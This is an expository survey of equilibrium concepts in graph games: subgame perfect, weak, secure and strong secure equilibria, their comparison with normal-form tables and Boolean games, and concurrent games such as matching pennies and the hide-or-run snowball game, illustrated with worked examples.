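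The labelling λ₁ reproduces the earlier test for Nash equilibria, since a play is a Nash equilibrium outcome exactly when it is λ₁-consistent. A play is the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with some fixed point of the function, a labelling that the function leaves unchanged. Brice proves this for prefix-independent games in which there is always a harshest λ-rational punishment. Boolean games always have one, because with only two payoffs there is always a smallest value.

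Higher demands never lead to lower labels in the next round. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games (journal version)* (2022) uses this property and a theorem of Alfred Tarski to show that a least fixed point always exists. Every play consistent with any other fixed point is also consistent with the least one, so it is enough to find the least one. In a Boolean game with omega-regular objectives, each round before the last changes at least one label from 0 to 1, so the process reaches the least fixed point after at most |V| rounds of change. With mean payoffs the rounds may go on forever, so Brice and his co-authors had to study the function itself.

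The number of rounds can be as large as the number of players. Suppose ten people sign one after another, and everyone wins only if all ten sign. After the first round, only the tenth signer's vertex has label 1. The ninth can then rely on the tenth, the eighth on the ninth, and so on back to the first, whose label rises to 1 in the tenth round.

### Weak subgame perfect equilibrium

To check subgame perfection, we have to consider players who change their strategies after infinitely many histories. A profile is a weak subgame perfect equilibrium if no player gains in any subgame by a finite deviation, meaning a change of strategy after only finitely many histories.

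To rule out profitable deviations that change finitely many moves, it is enough to check changes to a single move. Suppose that no change to a single move is profitable in any subgame, and let a player make finitely many changes. After the last change that the play meets, everyone follows the original strategies, so reversing that change cannot lower the player's payoff. The same is then true of the last remaining change, and so on. Reversing every change restores the player's original strategy, which therefore gives at least as high a payoff, so the changes together were not profitable.

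Suppose Ann is the only player. From x she can stay at x or leave for a sink z, where the token remains forever, and she wins if the token visits x infinitely often. The weak notion accepts the strategy of leaving whenever she is at x, although she would win by always staying.

If Ann changes the strategy "always leave" after only finitely many histories, she still eventually leaves x and loses. "Always leave" is therefore a weak subgame perfect equilibrium. But it isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because Ann wins by always staying, which changes her choice after infinitely many histories (x, xx, xxx and so on).

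Brice's weak negotiation function shows the difference in one formula. For a vertex v of player i, the new label is

wnego(λ)(v) = max over edges (v, w), inf over λ-consistent plays π from w, of player i's payoff for vπ.

The player chooses one move and must then assume the worst consistent continuation. When x has label 0, staying there is worth 0, because the play may still leave on the next move, and leaving is also worth 0. The label therefore stays at 0, and the play xz^ω remains consistent. The ordinary negotiation function instead lets Ann choose a whole strategy, so it gives x the label 1.

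Weak equilibria exist in more games than subgame perfect equilibria do. Brice notes that every prefix-independent game has a weak equilibrium, including the game with three ranked outcomes that had no subgame perfect equilibrium. In that game, it is a weak equilibrium for Ann always to pass and Bob always to move to t. Ann already gets the outcome she likes best. Bob would do better by passing forever, but passing finitely many times only delays the move to t.

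The weak notion is hard to defend as a theory of what sensible players do in the game with x and z, where Ann is the only player and loses even though she could win. It is more useful as a tool, because checking single moves is much easier than checking whole strategies, and the weak and full notions coincide in some games.

Brihaye and colleagues prove that, for reachability goals, a strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain in any subgame by a finite deviation, which changes the player's strategy after only finitely many histories. If a player gains by some deviation in a subgame, they go from losing to winning, so the new play reaches their target after finitely many moves. The player can follow the new strategy along this play until it reaches the target, and the old strategy after every other history. This finite deviation also wins, because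 nothing that happens after the visit can undo it.

The argument fails for safety goals, because a safe play has no moment at which the win becomes certain. If Ann's goal is never to visit z, "always leave" is again a weak subgame perfect equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails for Büchi objectives for the same reason. Weak and ordinary subgame perfect equilibria also coincide when the payoffs are continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a play determines its payoff to within any desired margin, as with discounting.

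### Secure equilibrium: ties go against the others

With payoffs of 0 and 1, ties are common because each player is indifferent among all the plays they win and among all the plays they lose. In the passing game, if Ann always passes, Bob loses whether he passes back or moves to t. Ann's result then depends only on Bob's choice, which neither Nash equilibrium nor subgame perfection determines.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2006), in *Games with secure equilibria*, broke these ties by having each player try first to win and then, among outcomes that give them the same result, to make the opponent lose. With Ann's payoff written first, Ann ranks the payoff pairs from best to worst as (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 1), and Bob ranks them as (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). A secure equilibrium is a profile in which neither player can reach a pair they rank higher by changing strategy alone.

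In the passing game from a, this leaves only the play in which both lose. Suppose the token ends at s, so that the payoffs are (0, 1). If Ann always passed instead, the payoffs would be (1, 0) if Bob moved to t at some point and (0, 0) if he never did. She prefers both to (0, 1), so the profile is not secure. For the same reason, no profile in which Bob moves the token to t is secure. If both always pass, neither wants to change, because Ann can affect the result only by moving to s and Bob only by moving to t, and either move would make the other player win.

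In the signing game both Nash equilibria are secure, because a player who refuses to sign after the other has signed loses too, and when both refuse, neither can be made worse off. So a secure equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. The converse also fails, since the plays that end at s come from equilibria that are subgame perfect but not secure. The 2012 paper by Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues combines the two notions in subgame perfect secure equilibrium, which requires the equilibrium to be secure after every history. This leaves only signing in the signing game and only endless passing in the passing game.

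For two players, we can restate security as a guarantee that depends on the payoffs:

- With payoffs (1, 1), Ann's strategy ensures that she wins every play that Bob wins, and Bob's strategy does the same for him. Otherwise one of them could keep their own win and take away the other's.
- With payoffs (1, 0), Ann's strategy wins against every strategy of Bob's. He has nothing to lose, so he would use any strategy that defeated her.
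- With payoffs (0, 0), each player's strategy defeats every strategy of the other's, as in any Nash equilibrium in which both lose.

The (1, 1) case originally motivated secure equilibria. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that, to verify a system with several components, it often suffices to prove that each component meets its specification provided that the others meet theirs. A secure equilibrium in which everyone wins gives this conditional guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that, for two players with Borel objectives, there is always a secure equilibrium whose payoffs are at least as good for both players as those of any other. These payoffs are (1, 1) in the signing game and (0, 0) in the passing game.

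With three or more players, hurting one opponent may help another. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) calls a Nash equilibrium secure if no player can keep the same payoff while making at least one opponent worse off and none better off. It compares this with the stricter "strongly secure" equilibrium, in which no player can keep the same payoff while making any opponent worse off.

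Some games have no secure equilibrium under the stricter rule. In a Boolean version of their counterexample, Ann chooses between two final vertices and wins at both, while Bob wins only at the first and Carol only at the second. Whichever vertex Ann chooses, she could switch to the other, still win, and make Bob or Carol lose. Under the milder rule both choices are secure, because a switch that makes one of them lose also makes the other win.

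De Pril and colleagues prove that secure equilibria exist for any number of players with Borel objectives and payoffs of 0 and 1. Their proof transforms the payoffs so that a Nash equilibrium of the new game is a secure equilibrium of the old one. In a game with n players, one such transformation gives each player n for winning, minus 1 for every other player who wins. No player benefits from giving up a win to make others lose, because that loses n and gains at most n − 1. In the passing game, a player gets 2 for winning alone, −1 when the other wins alone, and 0 for endless passing.

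### Is malice a sensible assumption?

We could equally break ties in the other players' favour. The table compares the rules in the passing game and in the variant where Bob wins at both s and t.

| How a player breaks ties | Bob wins at s | Bob wins at s or t |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Nash equilibrium) | all plays from a | plays ending at s or t |
| Against the other (secure equilibrium) | endless passing | plays ending at t |
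| In favour of the other | plays ending at s or t | plays ending at t, and the play in which Ann moves to s at once |

In the original game, malice leads to the worst result. Neither player wins, although each could let the other win without being worse off. In the variant, malice leads both players to win. Ann will not move to s, because Bob would win and she would lose, so Bob has to move to t to win. Goodwill does not guarantee this result. If Ann expects Bob to pass back forever, she moves to s at once, since she will lose either way and would rather let him win. But once the token has reached Bob, the play cannot end at s in equilibrium, because he could move to t instead and both would win.

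Malice seems a poor default assumption for predicting how people play. Two friends playing the passing game would probably agree to take turns letting each other win. The ties also arise partly because the payoffs record only winning and losing. If each pass lowered Bob's payoff even slightly, he would move to t at his first opportunity, and the secure equilibrium would describe the wrong game. Malice doesn't usually describe software components either, because a component that has met its specification does whatever its code does next.

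That last point is a good reason to assume malice when designing a system. The designer of one component may not know how the others break ties, but a guarantee that holds for the worst tie-breaking holds for every other kind. Ann's strategy in a secure equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1) wins whenever Bob wins, whether he is spiteful, generous or indifferent. The guarantee doesn't cover plays in which Bob loses, so it depends on Bob achieving his goal.

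### Strong secure equilibrium: coalitions

When two strangers exchange goods online, each may be happy to receive an item and send nothing back, and each may have accomplices. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, designed strong secure equilibrium for protocols that must work even when some participants are malicious in this way.

A group C of players has a harmful deviation if its members can change their strategies together, while everyone else keeps to the profile, so that every member of C gets at least as much as before and at least one player outside C gets less. A strong secure equilibrium is a profile with no harmful deviation by any group. This differs from the "strongly secure" equilibrium of De Pril and colleagues, which considers only one player at a time.

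Taken literally, the definition forbids only harm to outsiders. If everyone loses, no one can be harmed, so any profile in which everyone loses qualifies. One example is the profile in which Ann and Bob both refuse to sign, although both would gain by signing. Another is the profile in which Ann, alone in her game, always leaves x. Strong secure equilibria therefore need not be Nash equilibria.

This causes no trouble for protocols, because the designer wants an equilibrium in which all participants win. Nobody can then gain by deviating, so the profile is also a Nash equilibrium. The condition becomes that if the players outside C follow the protocol and every member of C wins, then everybody wins.

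Brice and colleagues count a participant as wronged, and so losing, if they send an item without receiving the other one. If the protocol just tells Ann and Bob to send their items, Ann can keep hers and wait for Bob's. He is then wronged and she is not, so she has a harmful deviation. With two participants, every protocol that completes the exchange allows a harmful deviation.

The usual remedy is a trusted third party who can force a cheat to deliver. In the model, this party is a player who loses whenever Ann or Bob is wronged, and so never has a reason to join an attack.

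Now suppose that no one is trustworthy, but Ann, Bob and Carol exchange items forever. For each pair, the third person is the intermediary, and anyone who cheats gets no further items from the others. If Carol helps Ann cheat Bob, Bob stops trading with both of them. Ann is content with what she took, but Carol has lost her exchanges with Bob and gained nothing. So no group that includes Carol has a harmful deviation of this kind, and Ann cannot cheat Bob without her.

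Strong secure equilibrium lies between two other approaches. It allows for attackers who harm others out of spite, but only when they lose nothing by it. The traditional definition of fairness covers every possible behaviour, including that of participants who would ruin themselves to hurt someone else. Brice and colleagues cite a theorem that no protocol can meet this standard without a trusted third party. Earlier game-theoretic work assumed that participants cheat only when they gain by it, which overlooks spite.

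The objectives can also model a hostile opponent. A player who wins every play cannot be harmed, and so will join any attack. If Ann's only opponent, Bob, is such a player, then a strong secure equilibrium in which she wins exists exactly when she has a winning strategy, because Bob would use any strategy that defeated her. The old model with a hostile environment is therefore a special case.

The protection fails if the players have interests that the objectives leave out. Ann might pay Carol, outside the game, more than Carol's exchanges with Bob are worth. Carol would then have a reason to help Ann, and Bob would lose his guarantee. A designer who worries about such payments can model Carol as a player who always wins. The equilibrium must then also withstand her attacks, so Ann and Bob can no longer rely on her as their intermediary.

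## Comparison with games in normal form

Many standard examples in game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are games in normal form. Each player picks one strategy from a list, all players choose at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Brice points out that this form cannot express how one player's action creates new options for another.

Every graph game has a normal form. Once the starting vertex is fixed, the players' strategies determine a single play. So we can list Ann's strategies as rows and Bob's as columns, and write the payoffs of the resulting play in each cell. The table has the same Nash equilibria as the graph game, because whether strategies form a Nash equilibrium depends only on comparing the payoffs of whole strategies.

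### The passing game as a table

If Ann and Bob use only positional strategies, the passing game from a has the following table. Dots mark the three equilibria found earlier.

| | Bob passes | Bob moves to t |
|---|---|---|
| Ann passes | (0, 0) • | (1, 0) • |
| Ann moves to s | (0, 1) • | (0, 1) |

To check a cell, we compare Ann's payoff with her payoffs in the same column, and Bob's with his payoffs in the same row.

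The table of all strategies has uncountably many rows, but most of them are duplicates. Ann never gets another turn after she moves to s, so only the first turn at which her strategy makes that move can affect the play. We can therefore merge all her strategies that first move to s at her m-th turn into one row, with m = ∞ if she never does. Similarly, Bob chooses the turn n at which he moves to t, with n = ∞ if he never does.

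| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | … | n = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | … | (0, 1) • |
| m = 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | … | (0, 1) • |
| m = 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | … | (0, 1) • |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| m = ∞ | (1, 0) • | (1, 0) • | (1, 0) • | … | (0, 0) • |

Ann's m-th turn comes just before Bob's m-th turn. If m is finite and m ≤ n, she stops first and Bob wins. If n < m, Bob stops first and Ann wins.

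The equilibria are exactly the pairs in which at least one player never stops. If m and n are both finite, the player who stops first loses but would win by never stopping, because the other player would then stop. The remaining pairs are the equilibria described earlier, in which one player always passes, so the other cannot win.

The four corners of this table form the positional table. In each row of the positional table, Bob's payoff is the same in both columns, which wrongly suggests that his choice has no effect on his own result. In the larger table, if Ann plans to stop at her second turn, Bob wins by waiting and loses by moving to t at his first turn.

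### What the conversion costs

Suppose Ann and Bob own ten vertices each, with two edges leaving every vertex. The graph has only forty edges, but each player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positional strategies, so the positional table has 1,048,576 cells. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may therefore take exponential time relative to the size of the graph.

Allowing only positional strategies keeps the table finite but can change which strategies are equilibria. In the earlier example, Ann must send the token to both x and y infinitely often. If she is the only player, both of her positional strategies lose, so the table has two cells with payoff 0, and both strategies are equilibria of the table. Neither is an equilibrium of the game itself, because she can win by alternating between x and y.

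A table of positional strategies may also have no equilibrium even though the full game has one. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) gives an example in which the players have 2, 2 and 4 positional strategies, so the table has only 16 cells. Each player ranks four outcomes, which are the three final vertices and endless play. Such a game, with finitely many ranked outcomes, always has an equilibrium if the players can use memory.

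Even with payoffs of 0 and 1, a game may have no positional profile that is an equilibrium from every starting vertex. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* gives an example with six players in a circle, each of whom passes the token to a neighbour. Players 1, 3 and 5 want the token to get more than one step away from them at some point, and players 2, 4 and 6 want it never to do so. None of the 2⁶ = 64 positional profiles is an equilibrium from all six starting vertices.

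Suppose players 1, 3 and 5 all pass clockwise. Players 2, 4 and 6 then do best to send the token straight back. But player 1 can then win by passing anticlockwise to player 6, who sends the token on to player 5, two steps from player 1. The other cases are similar. The same paper proves that, with reachability and safety goals, there is always an equilibrium in which the players' choices depend only on the current vertex, if they may randomise.

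### Two games with the same table

In the signing game, Ann decides first and Bob is asked only if she signs. Both win if both sign, and both lose otherwise. If they instead decided at the same time, in separate rooms and with the same goals, the game would have the same table.

| | Bob signs | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann signs | (1, 1) • | (0, 0) |
| Ann refuses | (0, 0) | (0, 0) • |

In the first game, mutual refusal rests on a non-credible threat, and subgame perfection rules it out. In the second, Bob decides without knowing whether Ann has signed, so the only subgame is the whole game and both equilibria are subgame perfect. The game in which Bob decides first and Ann second also has the same table. The table therefore does not show who moves first or whether either player sees the other's choice.

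### Does the table contain everything that matters?

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. They argued that an answer should agree with backward induction, which works out the last decisions first, and should survive the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. It should also be invariant, meaning that it depends only on the reduced normal form, the table left after merging strategies that give all players the same payoffs.

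We can see the case for invariance in the signing game:

1. Bob's decision matters only if Ann signs.
2. So he loses nothing if he writes down in advance what he will do in that case.
3. He then decides without knowing Ann's choice, which is the simultaneous game.
4. A theory of rational play should not give different answers to the same decision problem because somebody asks the question at a different time.

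Subgame perfection does distinguish the two games, since the first has one subgame perfect equilibrium and the second has two. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe the general result behind this argument in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*. In 1952 F. B. Thompson listed several ways to redraw a game that leave the players' decisions essentially unchanged. A series of these changes can turn one game into another exactly when the two have the same reduced normal form, but the changes can affect whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

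The table gives a reason to reject the second equilibrium, mutual refusal, so rejecting it is consistent with invariance. Signing weakly dominates refusing for both players, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better. Eric van Damme proved a more general result in 1984 using proper equilibrium, in which players make mistakes with small probability and worse mistakes are much rarer. Every proper equilibrium of a table corresponds to an equilibrium that respects backward induction in every game with that table.

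A defender of subgame perfection can object to the second step of the argument. If Bob's note binds him, he has committed himself, which he could not do in the original game. If it doesn't bind him, he still has to decide when Ann signs, and he will sign regardless of the note. The disagreement is about whether a plan made beforehand is the same decision as the choices made during the game. A perfectly rational player might foresee every choice and plan accordingly, in which case the timing makes no difference. But in the equilibrium where both refuse, Bob's plan for the case in which Ann signs doesn't lower his expected payoff, because he is sure that she won't.

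Dominance also gives a less clear answer in the passing game. In the infinite table, the strategy of never stopping weakly dominates every other strategy for both players. The strategies that remain after we delete the dominated ones depend on which player's we delete first.

| Strategies deleted first | Plays that remain |
|---|---|
| Ann's | those that end at t, and endless passing |
| Bob's | those that end at s, and endless passing |
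| both players' at once | endless passing |

If we delete Ann's first, she never stops, and Bob loses with every strategy. None of his strategies is then worse than another, so we cannot delete any. *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game* makes a related point about games that repeated deletion does solve. The table doesn't show in which order to delete strategies, but a suitable game with an order of moves does. The passing game has no last move, so backward induction cannot start there, and every play is the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

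Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger raise a different objection, that payoffs can coincide for two reasons. In the sequential signing game, if Ann refuses, nobody asks Bob, so the play is the same whatever he planned. In the simultaneous game, "Ann refuses and Bob signs" and "both refuse" are different events that happen to have the same payoffs. Writing plays in the cells instead of payoffs keeps the two cases apart. This matters especially in Boolean games, where two players can have only four pairs of payoffs, however many plays there are.

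Even a table of plays loses information when we merge duplicate strategies. An example is a short version of the passing game with three turns, taken by Ann, Bob and Ann again. At each turn the player may stop the game or pass. There are four plays: Ann stops at once (A), Bob stops (B), Ann stops at her second turn (C), or nobody stops (D).

| | Bob stops | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | A | A |
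| Ann passes, then stops | B | C |
| Ann passes twice | B | D |

Ann has four strategies in this game, and the table merges the two that stop at once. We can now ask whether some game has exactly this table without any merging:

- Bob has two strategies, so he makes one decision with two options. Ann has three, so she makes one decision with three options.
- Since there are only four plays, just one option of the first player to move can lead to the other's decision. The remaining options must end the game.
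- If Ann moved first, two of her rows would each contain the same play twice, but only the top row does.
- If Bob moved first, one of his columns would contain a single play throughout, and neither does.

So no such game exists. To recover the order of moves, we would have to know which strategies the table had merged. The objection shows that the table does not fully describe the game, but it does not refute the claim that the table is enough for choosing an equilibrium.

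*Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels, 1993) describes a property of subgames, strategic independence, that can be identified from the reduced normal form. The paper uses it to define subgames of a table and a counterpart of subgame perfection. Any rule that uses only the reduced normal form must treat the two signing games alike. If it rejects mutual refusal when Bob decides second, it must also reject it when the two decide in separate rooms, where subgame perfection allows it.

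*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) defines solutions on the normal form, as sets of equilibria, but requires each set to contain a profile that respects backward induction in the original game. By contrast, Battigalli, in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, discusses a theory by Lin and Palfrey whose predictions can change when we merge duplicate strategies. In this theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another. The change could happen if some players choose at random. In the short passing game, a player who picks one of Ann's four strategies at random stops at once with probability 1/2, but with the three strategies left after merging, the probability is 1/3.

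### Why some tables have no equilibrium

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails at the same time. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ann shows tails | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

In every cell one player loses and could win by turning their coin over, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game in normal form with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. In this game's equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2 and wins half the time.

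We can turn matching pennies into a graph game by letting Ann choose first and Bob second. Bob now sees her coin, so he has four strategies, each a rule for replying to it.

| | Always heads | Always tails | Copy Ann | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) • |
| Ann shows tails | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) • |

Bob's strategy in the last column wins whatever Ann does, and both cells in that column are equilibria. In the simultaneous game, Bob also has a winning answer to each of Ann's choices, but no single strategy contains both answers. The graph game has such a strategy because Bob sees Ann's move before he makes his own.

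Turn-based Boolean games with omega-regular objectives always have an equilibrium because they are determined: when one player faces all the others, one side has a winning strategy. The existence proof uses this property to obtain punishments. In matching pennies, neither side has a strategy that could serve as a punishment, because every choice loses to some reply.

Games can be determined even if the players do not take turns. In the games of *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, the players bid at the same time for the right to move the token, and the highest bidder pays the others. If a fixed order of the players at each vertex settles ties and the rounding of payments, these games are determined, and the paper deduces that they always have an equilibrium without randomisation.

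The payoffs matter too, because a turn-based game with costs instead of wins and losses may have no equilibrium. *Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) has an example in which one more trip round a loop always lowers the cost of reaching a target, much as waiting one more round always helped the player who wanted to arrive as late as possible.

### The other Boolean games

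In 2001 Paul Harrenstein, Wiebe van der Hoek, John-Jules Meyer and Cees Witteveen introduced a different model under the name "Boolean game". It had two players with opposite goals. In 2006 Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, in *Boolean games revisited*, extended it to any number of players, whose goals may overlap. A game consists of:

- a set of players
- a set of propositional variables, each of which belongs to exactly one player
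- a formula for each player, which is that player's goal

In a Boolean game in normal form, all players set their variables to true or false once, at the same time. A player gets 1 if their formula is true and 0 if it is false. Ownership and payoffs resemble those in graph games, but there is no token, and players don't see each other's choices. *Expressiveness and Nash Equilibrium in Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the players set their variables in each of infinitely many rounds.

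Suppose Ann sets p and wants p ↔ q, which is true when p and q have the same value. Bob sets q and wants the opposite, ¬(p ↔ q). If both set their variables to true, Ann wins, but Bob could win by changing q to false. Ann could then win by changing p to false, and so on. The game is matching pennies in logical notation, and it has no equilibrium without randomisation.

Bonzon and colleagues show that an assignment is an equilibrium exactly when each player's goal is either true or impossible given the values of the other players' variables. If two players have opposite goals, an equilibrium therefore exists only when one of them has a winning strategy. In the example, Ann has no winning strategy because Bob can defeat her goal whichever value p takes, and Bob has none either.

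Formulas can be far shorter than tables. In one example, n prisoners in separate cells each either denounce their accomplices or cover for them. Those who denounce go free, and if nobody denounces, everyone goes free. A table for 30 prisoners needs 30 × 2³⁰ numbers, more than 32 billion. But if Cᵢ means that prisoner i covers for the others, the goal of prisoner i is (C₁ ∧ … ∧ C₃₀) ∨ ¬Cᵢ. The game has two equilibria, everybody covering and everybody denouncing, and all the prisoners go free in both.

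This brevity makes questions about the game harder to answer. If the game is given as a table, we can look for an equilibrium without randomisation by checking every cell, in time polynomial in the table's length. If it is given by formulas, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, even with two players and opposite goals. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of the form "is there a choice of A such that a given condition holds for every choice of B?", where the condition is easy to check. It includes all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

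The hardness proof uses matching pennies. It starts with any formula Φ whose variables fall into two groups, A and B, and asks whether some setting of A makes Φ true for every setting of B. Bonzon and colleagues turn this question into a game in which Ann sets A and a new variable x, and Bob sets B and a new variable y. Ann's goal is Φ ∨ (x ↔ y), and Bob's is its negation.

If the answer is yes, Ann can choose that setting of A and win whatever Bob does. If the answer is no, Bob can respond to any choice of hers by making Φ false and y different from x, so she has no winning strategy. Bob never has a winning strategy, because Ann can always set x equal to his y. So the game has an equilibrium exactly when the answer is yes.

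As with Muller objectives, how we write the goals affects the complexity. If every player's goal is a disjunction of conjunctions, such as (p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q), the problem is only NP-complete, and it remains so even with two players, one of whom controls a single variable. For turn-based games on graphs with omega-regular objectives, the answer to the same question is always yes.

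## Comparison with concurrent games

In a concurrent game, several players may choose at the same vertex simultaneously, and their choices together determine where the token goes. The rest of the model stays the same. Concurrent games suit systems whose parts act without waiting for each other, such as two devices that may start sending on the same wireless channel at the same moment.

### Actions and a transition table

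Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, define a concurrent game by these parts:

- finite sets of vertices, players and actions
- a function Mov that lists the actions available to each player at each vertex, always at least one
- a function Tab that takes a vertex and one action from every player and returns the next vertex
- each player's preferences over plays, which in the Boolean case are just an objective

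A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which, at every vertex, at most one player has more than one action. In the passing game, Ann has two actions at a, "pass" and "stop", and Bob has only one, "wait". The transitions from a are Tab(a, pass, wait) = b and Tab(a, stop, wait) = s.

If ten players each have two actions at a vertex, the table Tab has 1,024 entries for that vertex alone, compared with two if only one of them has a choice.

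Some systems have no natural order of moves. In a timed game, for example, every player picks a delay and an action, and the player with the shortest delay makes the next move. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so a vertex cannot have an owner.

### A simultaneous move is a hidden move

Choices are effectively simultaneous if the players don't know each other's choices when they make their own. If Ann writes hers on a slip of paper and Bob then makes his without reading it, the game is the same as if they had chosen at the same instant. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015) uses this idea to translate every concurrent game into a turn-based one. The players move one after another in a fixed order, and the intermediate vertices look alike to everybody, so players who move later don't learn the earlier choices. The theorems about winning regions and equilibria don't carry over to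 the new game, because they assume that everyone sees every move.

*Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* uses two versions of a concurrent game between two sides, Ann and Bob, to test whether the game is determined. In one version Ann always reveals her choice first, and in the other Bob does, which gives the opponent an advantage. A winning strategy without randomisation has to beat every strategy of the opponent, including one that happens to guess all its moves. So a side has a winning strategy in the concurrent game exactly when it wins the version in which it reveals first. The concurrent game is therefore determined exactly when at least one side wins despite revealing first.

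Ordinary turn-based algorithms can therefore also determine whether Ann can be certain of winning a concurrent game, by solving the version in which she reveals her move first.

### Matching pennies at one vertex

Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies at a vertex m. If their coins match, the token goes to t, where Ann wins, and otherwise it goes to s, where Bob wins. As in the table version, neither has a winning strategy, and there is no equilibrium without randomisation.

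A single vertex like this can remove the equilibria from a game that is otherwise turn-based. Bouyer and colleagues show this with a construction, described here for 0/1 payoffs. It starts with a turn-based game from v, in which Ann has an omega-regular objective, and adds m before v. If the coins match, the token goes to v, and Ann wins if she then meets her objective. If they differ, the token stays at s forever. Bob wins only in this second case.

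- If Ann has a winning strategy from v, there is no equilibrium. When the token goes to s, Ann could turn her coin over and win from v. When it goes to v, Bob could turn his over and win at s.
- If she has none, then by determinacy Bob has a strategy that defeats her from v. It is then an equilibrium for them to show different coins and for Bob to play that strategy if the token ever gets to v.

So to find out whether an equilibrium exists, one has to find out who wins from v.

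If the players may randomise, each play still gives Ann 0 or 1, but the payoff she can guarantee is now a probability of winning. If she shows heads with probability p, she wins with probability p when Bob shows heads and 1 − p when he shows tails. She can therefore guarantee the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 1/2. By the same calculation, Bob can hold her to 1/2.

This number is the value of the game for Ann, the highest probability of winning that she can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, recall that with finitely many actions and a Borel objective, Bob can keep her probability of winning down to this value, or as close to it as he likes. In a turn-based game without chance moves, determinacy means that the value is 0 or 1.

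A player who randomises may win with probability 1 without being able to force a win. This happens if the game is changed so that the token stays at m when the coins differ. Bob can counter any fixed sequence of coins that Ann plans, but if she tosses her coin in every round, it matches his with probability 1/2 each time, whatever he does. The probability that the token is still at m after k rounds is 2^(−k), so she wins with probability 1. The coins could still differ forever, so researchers say that she wins almost surely but not surely. Turn-based games without chance moves don't have this gap, because if a player cannot win surely, the opponent has a strategy that surely defeats them.

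### Hide-or-run: a best probability that nobody attains

In the hide-or-run game, Ann hides behind a rock and wants to get home dry, and Bob has a single snowball. In each round, Ann chooses whether to hide or run, and Bob simultaneously chooses whether to wait or throw. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits the game to Kumar and Shiau, who published it in 1981.

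| | Bob waits | Bob throws |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hides | another round | Ann gets home, since the snowball is gone |
| Ann runs | Ann gets home | the snowball hits Ann |

Ann wins if she gets home. Bob wins if the snowball hits her or if she hides forever.

The game is easy when moves are visible. If Bob sees Ann's move before he makes his, he throws exactly when she runs, and she never gets home. If Ann sees his first, she runs when he waits and hides when he throws, and she gets home in the first round.

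Suppose that Ann and Bob move simultaneously and that Ann runs with probability ε > 0 in every round. Bob can throw only once, so the snowball hits her with probability at most ε, whichever round he chooses. With probability 1 she eventually runs, so she wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

Kiefer and colleagues calculate the exact probability P that she wins if Bob throws with probability x in every round:

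P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P.

The first term covers the case in which Ann runs and Bob waits, and the second the case in which she hides and he throws. In the third, she hides and he waits, and the game starts again. Solving for P gives

P = 1 − εx / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, Ann wins with probability 0.947 if x is 0.1, 0.909 if x is 0.5, and 0.9 if Bob throws at once. Throwing at once is Bob's best reply, and Ann then wins with probability exactly 1 − ε.

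Ann can make ε as small as she likes, so the value of the game for her is 1. But she has no strategy that wins with probability 1 against every reply. If her strategy is never to run while Bob waits, he wins by waiting forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which she runs with some probability p above 0. Bob can wait until that round and then throw, hitting her with probability p.

Ann's strategies that guarantee a win with probability 1 − ε don't lead to a best strategy as ε shrinks, because at ε = 0 she hides forever and loses if Bob waits. A smaller ε also makes the game longer. If Bob waits, Ann takes 100 rounds on average to win with a 99% guarantee, and a million with a 99.9999% guarantee.

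The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even if both players randomise. For any ε above 0, Ann can switch to a strategy that wins with probability 1 − ε, so she would have to win with probability 1 in an equilibrium. But against any strategy of hers, Bob has a reply that wins with positive probability, so he would switch to it. Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply because each player has infinitely many strategies. For any ε above 0, there are still strategy profiles from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategy.

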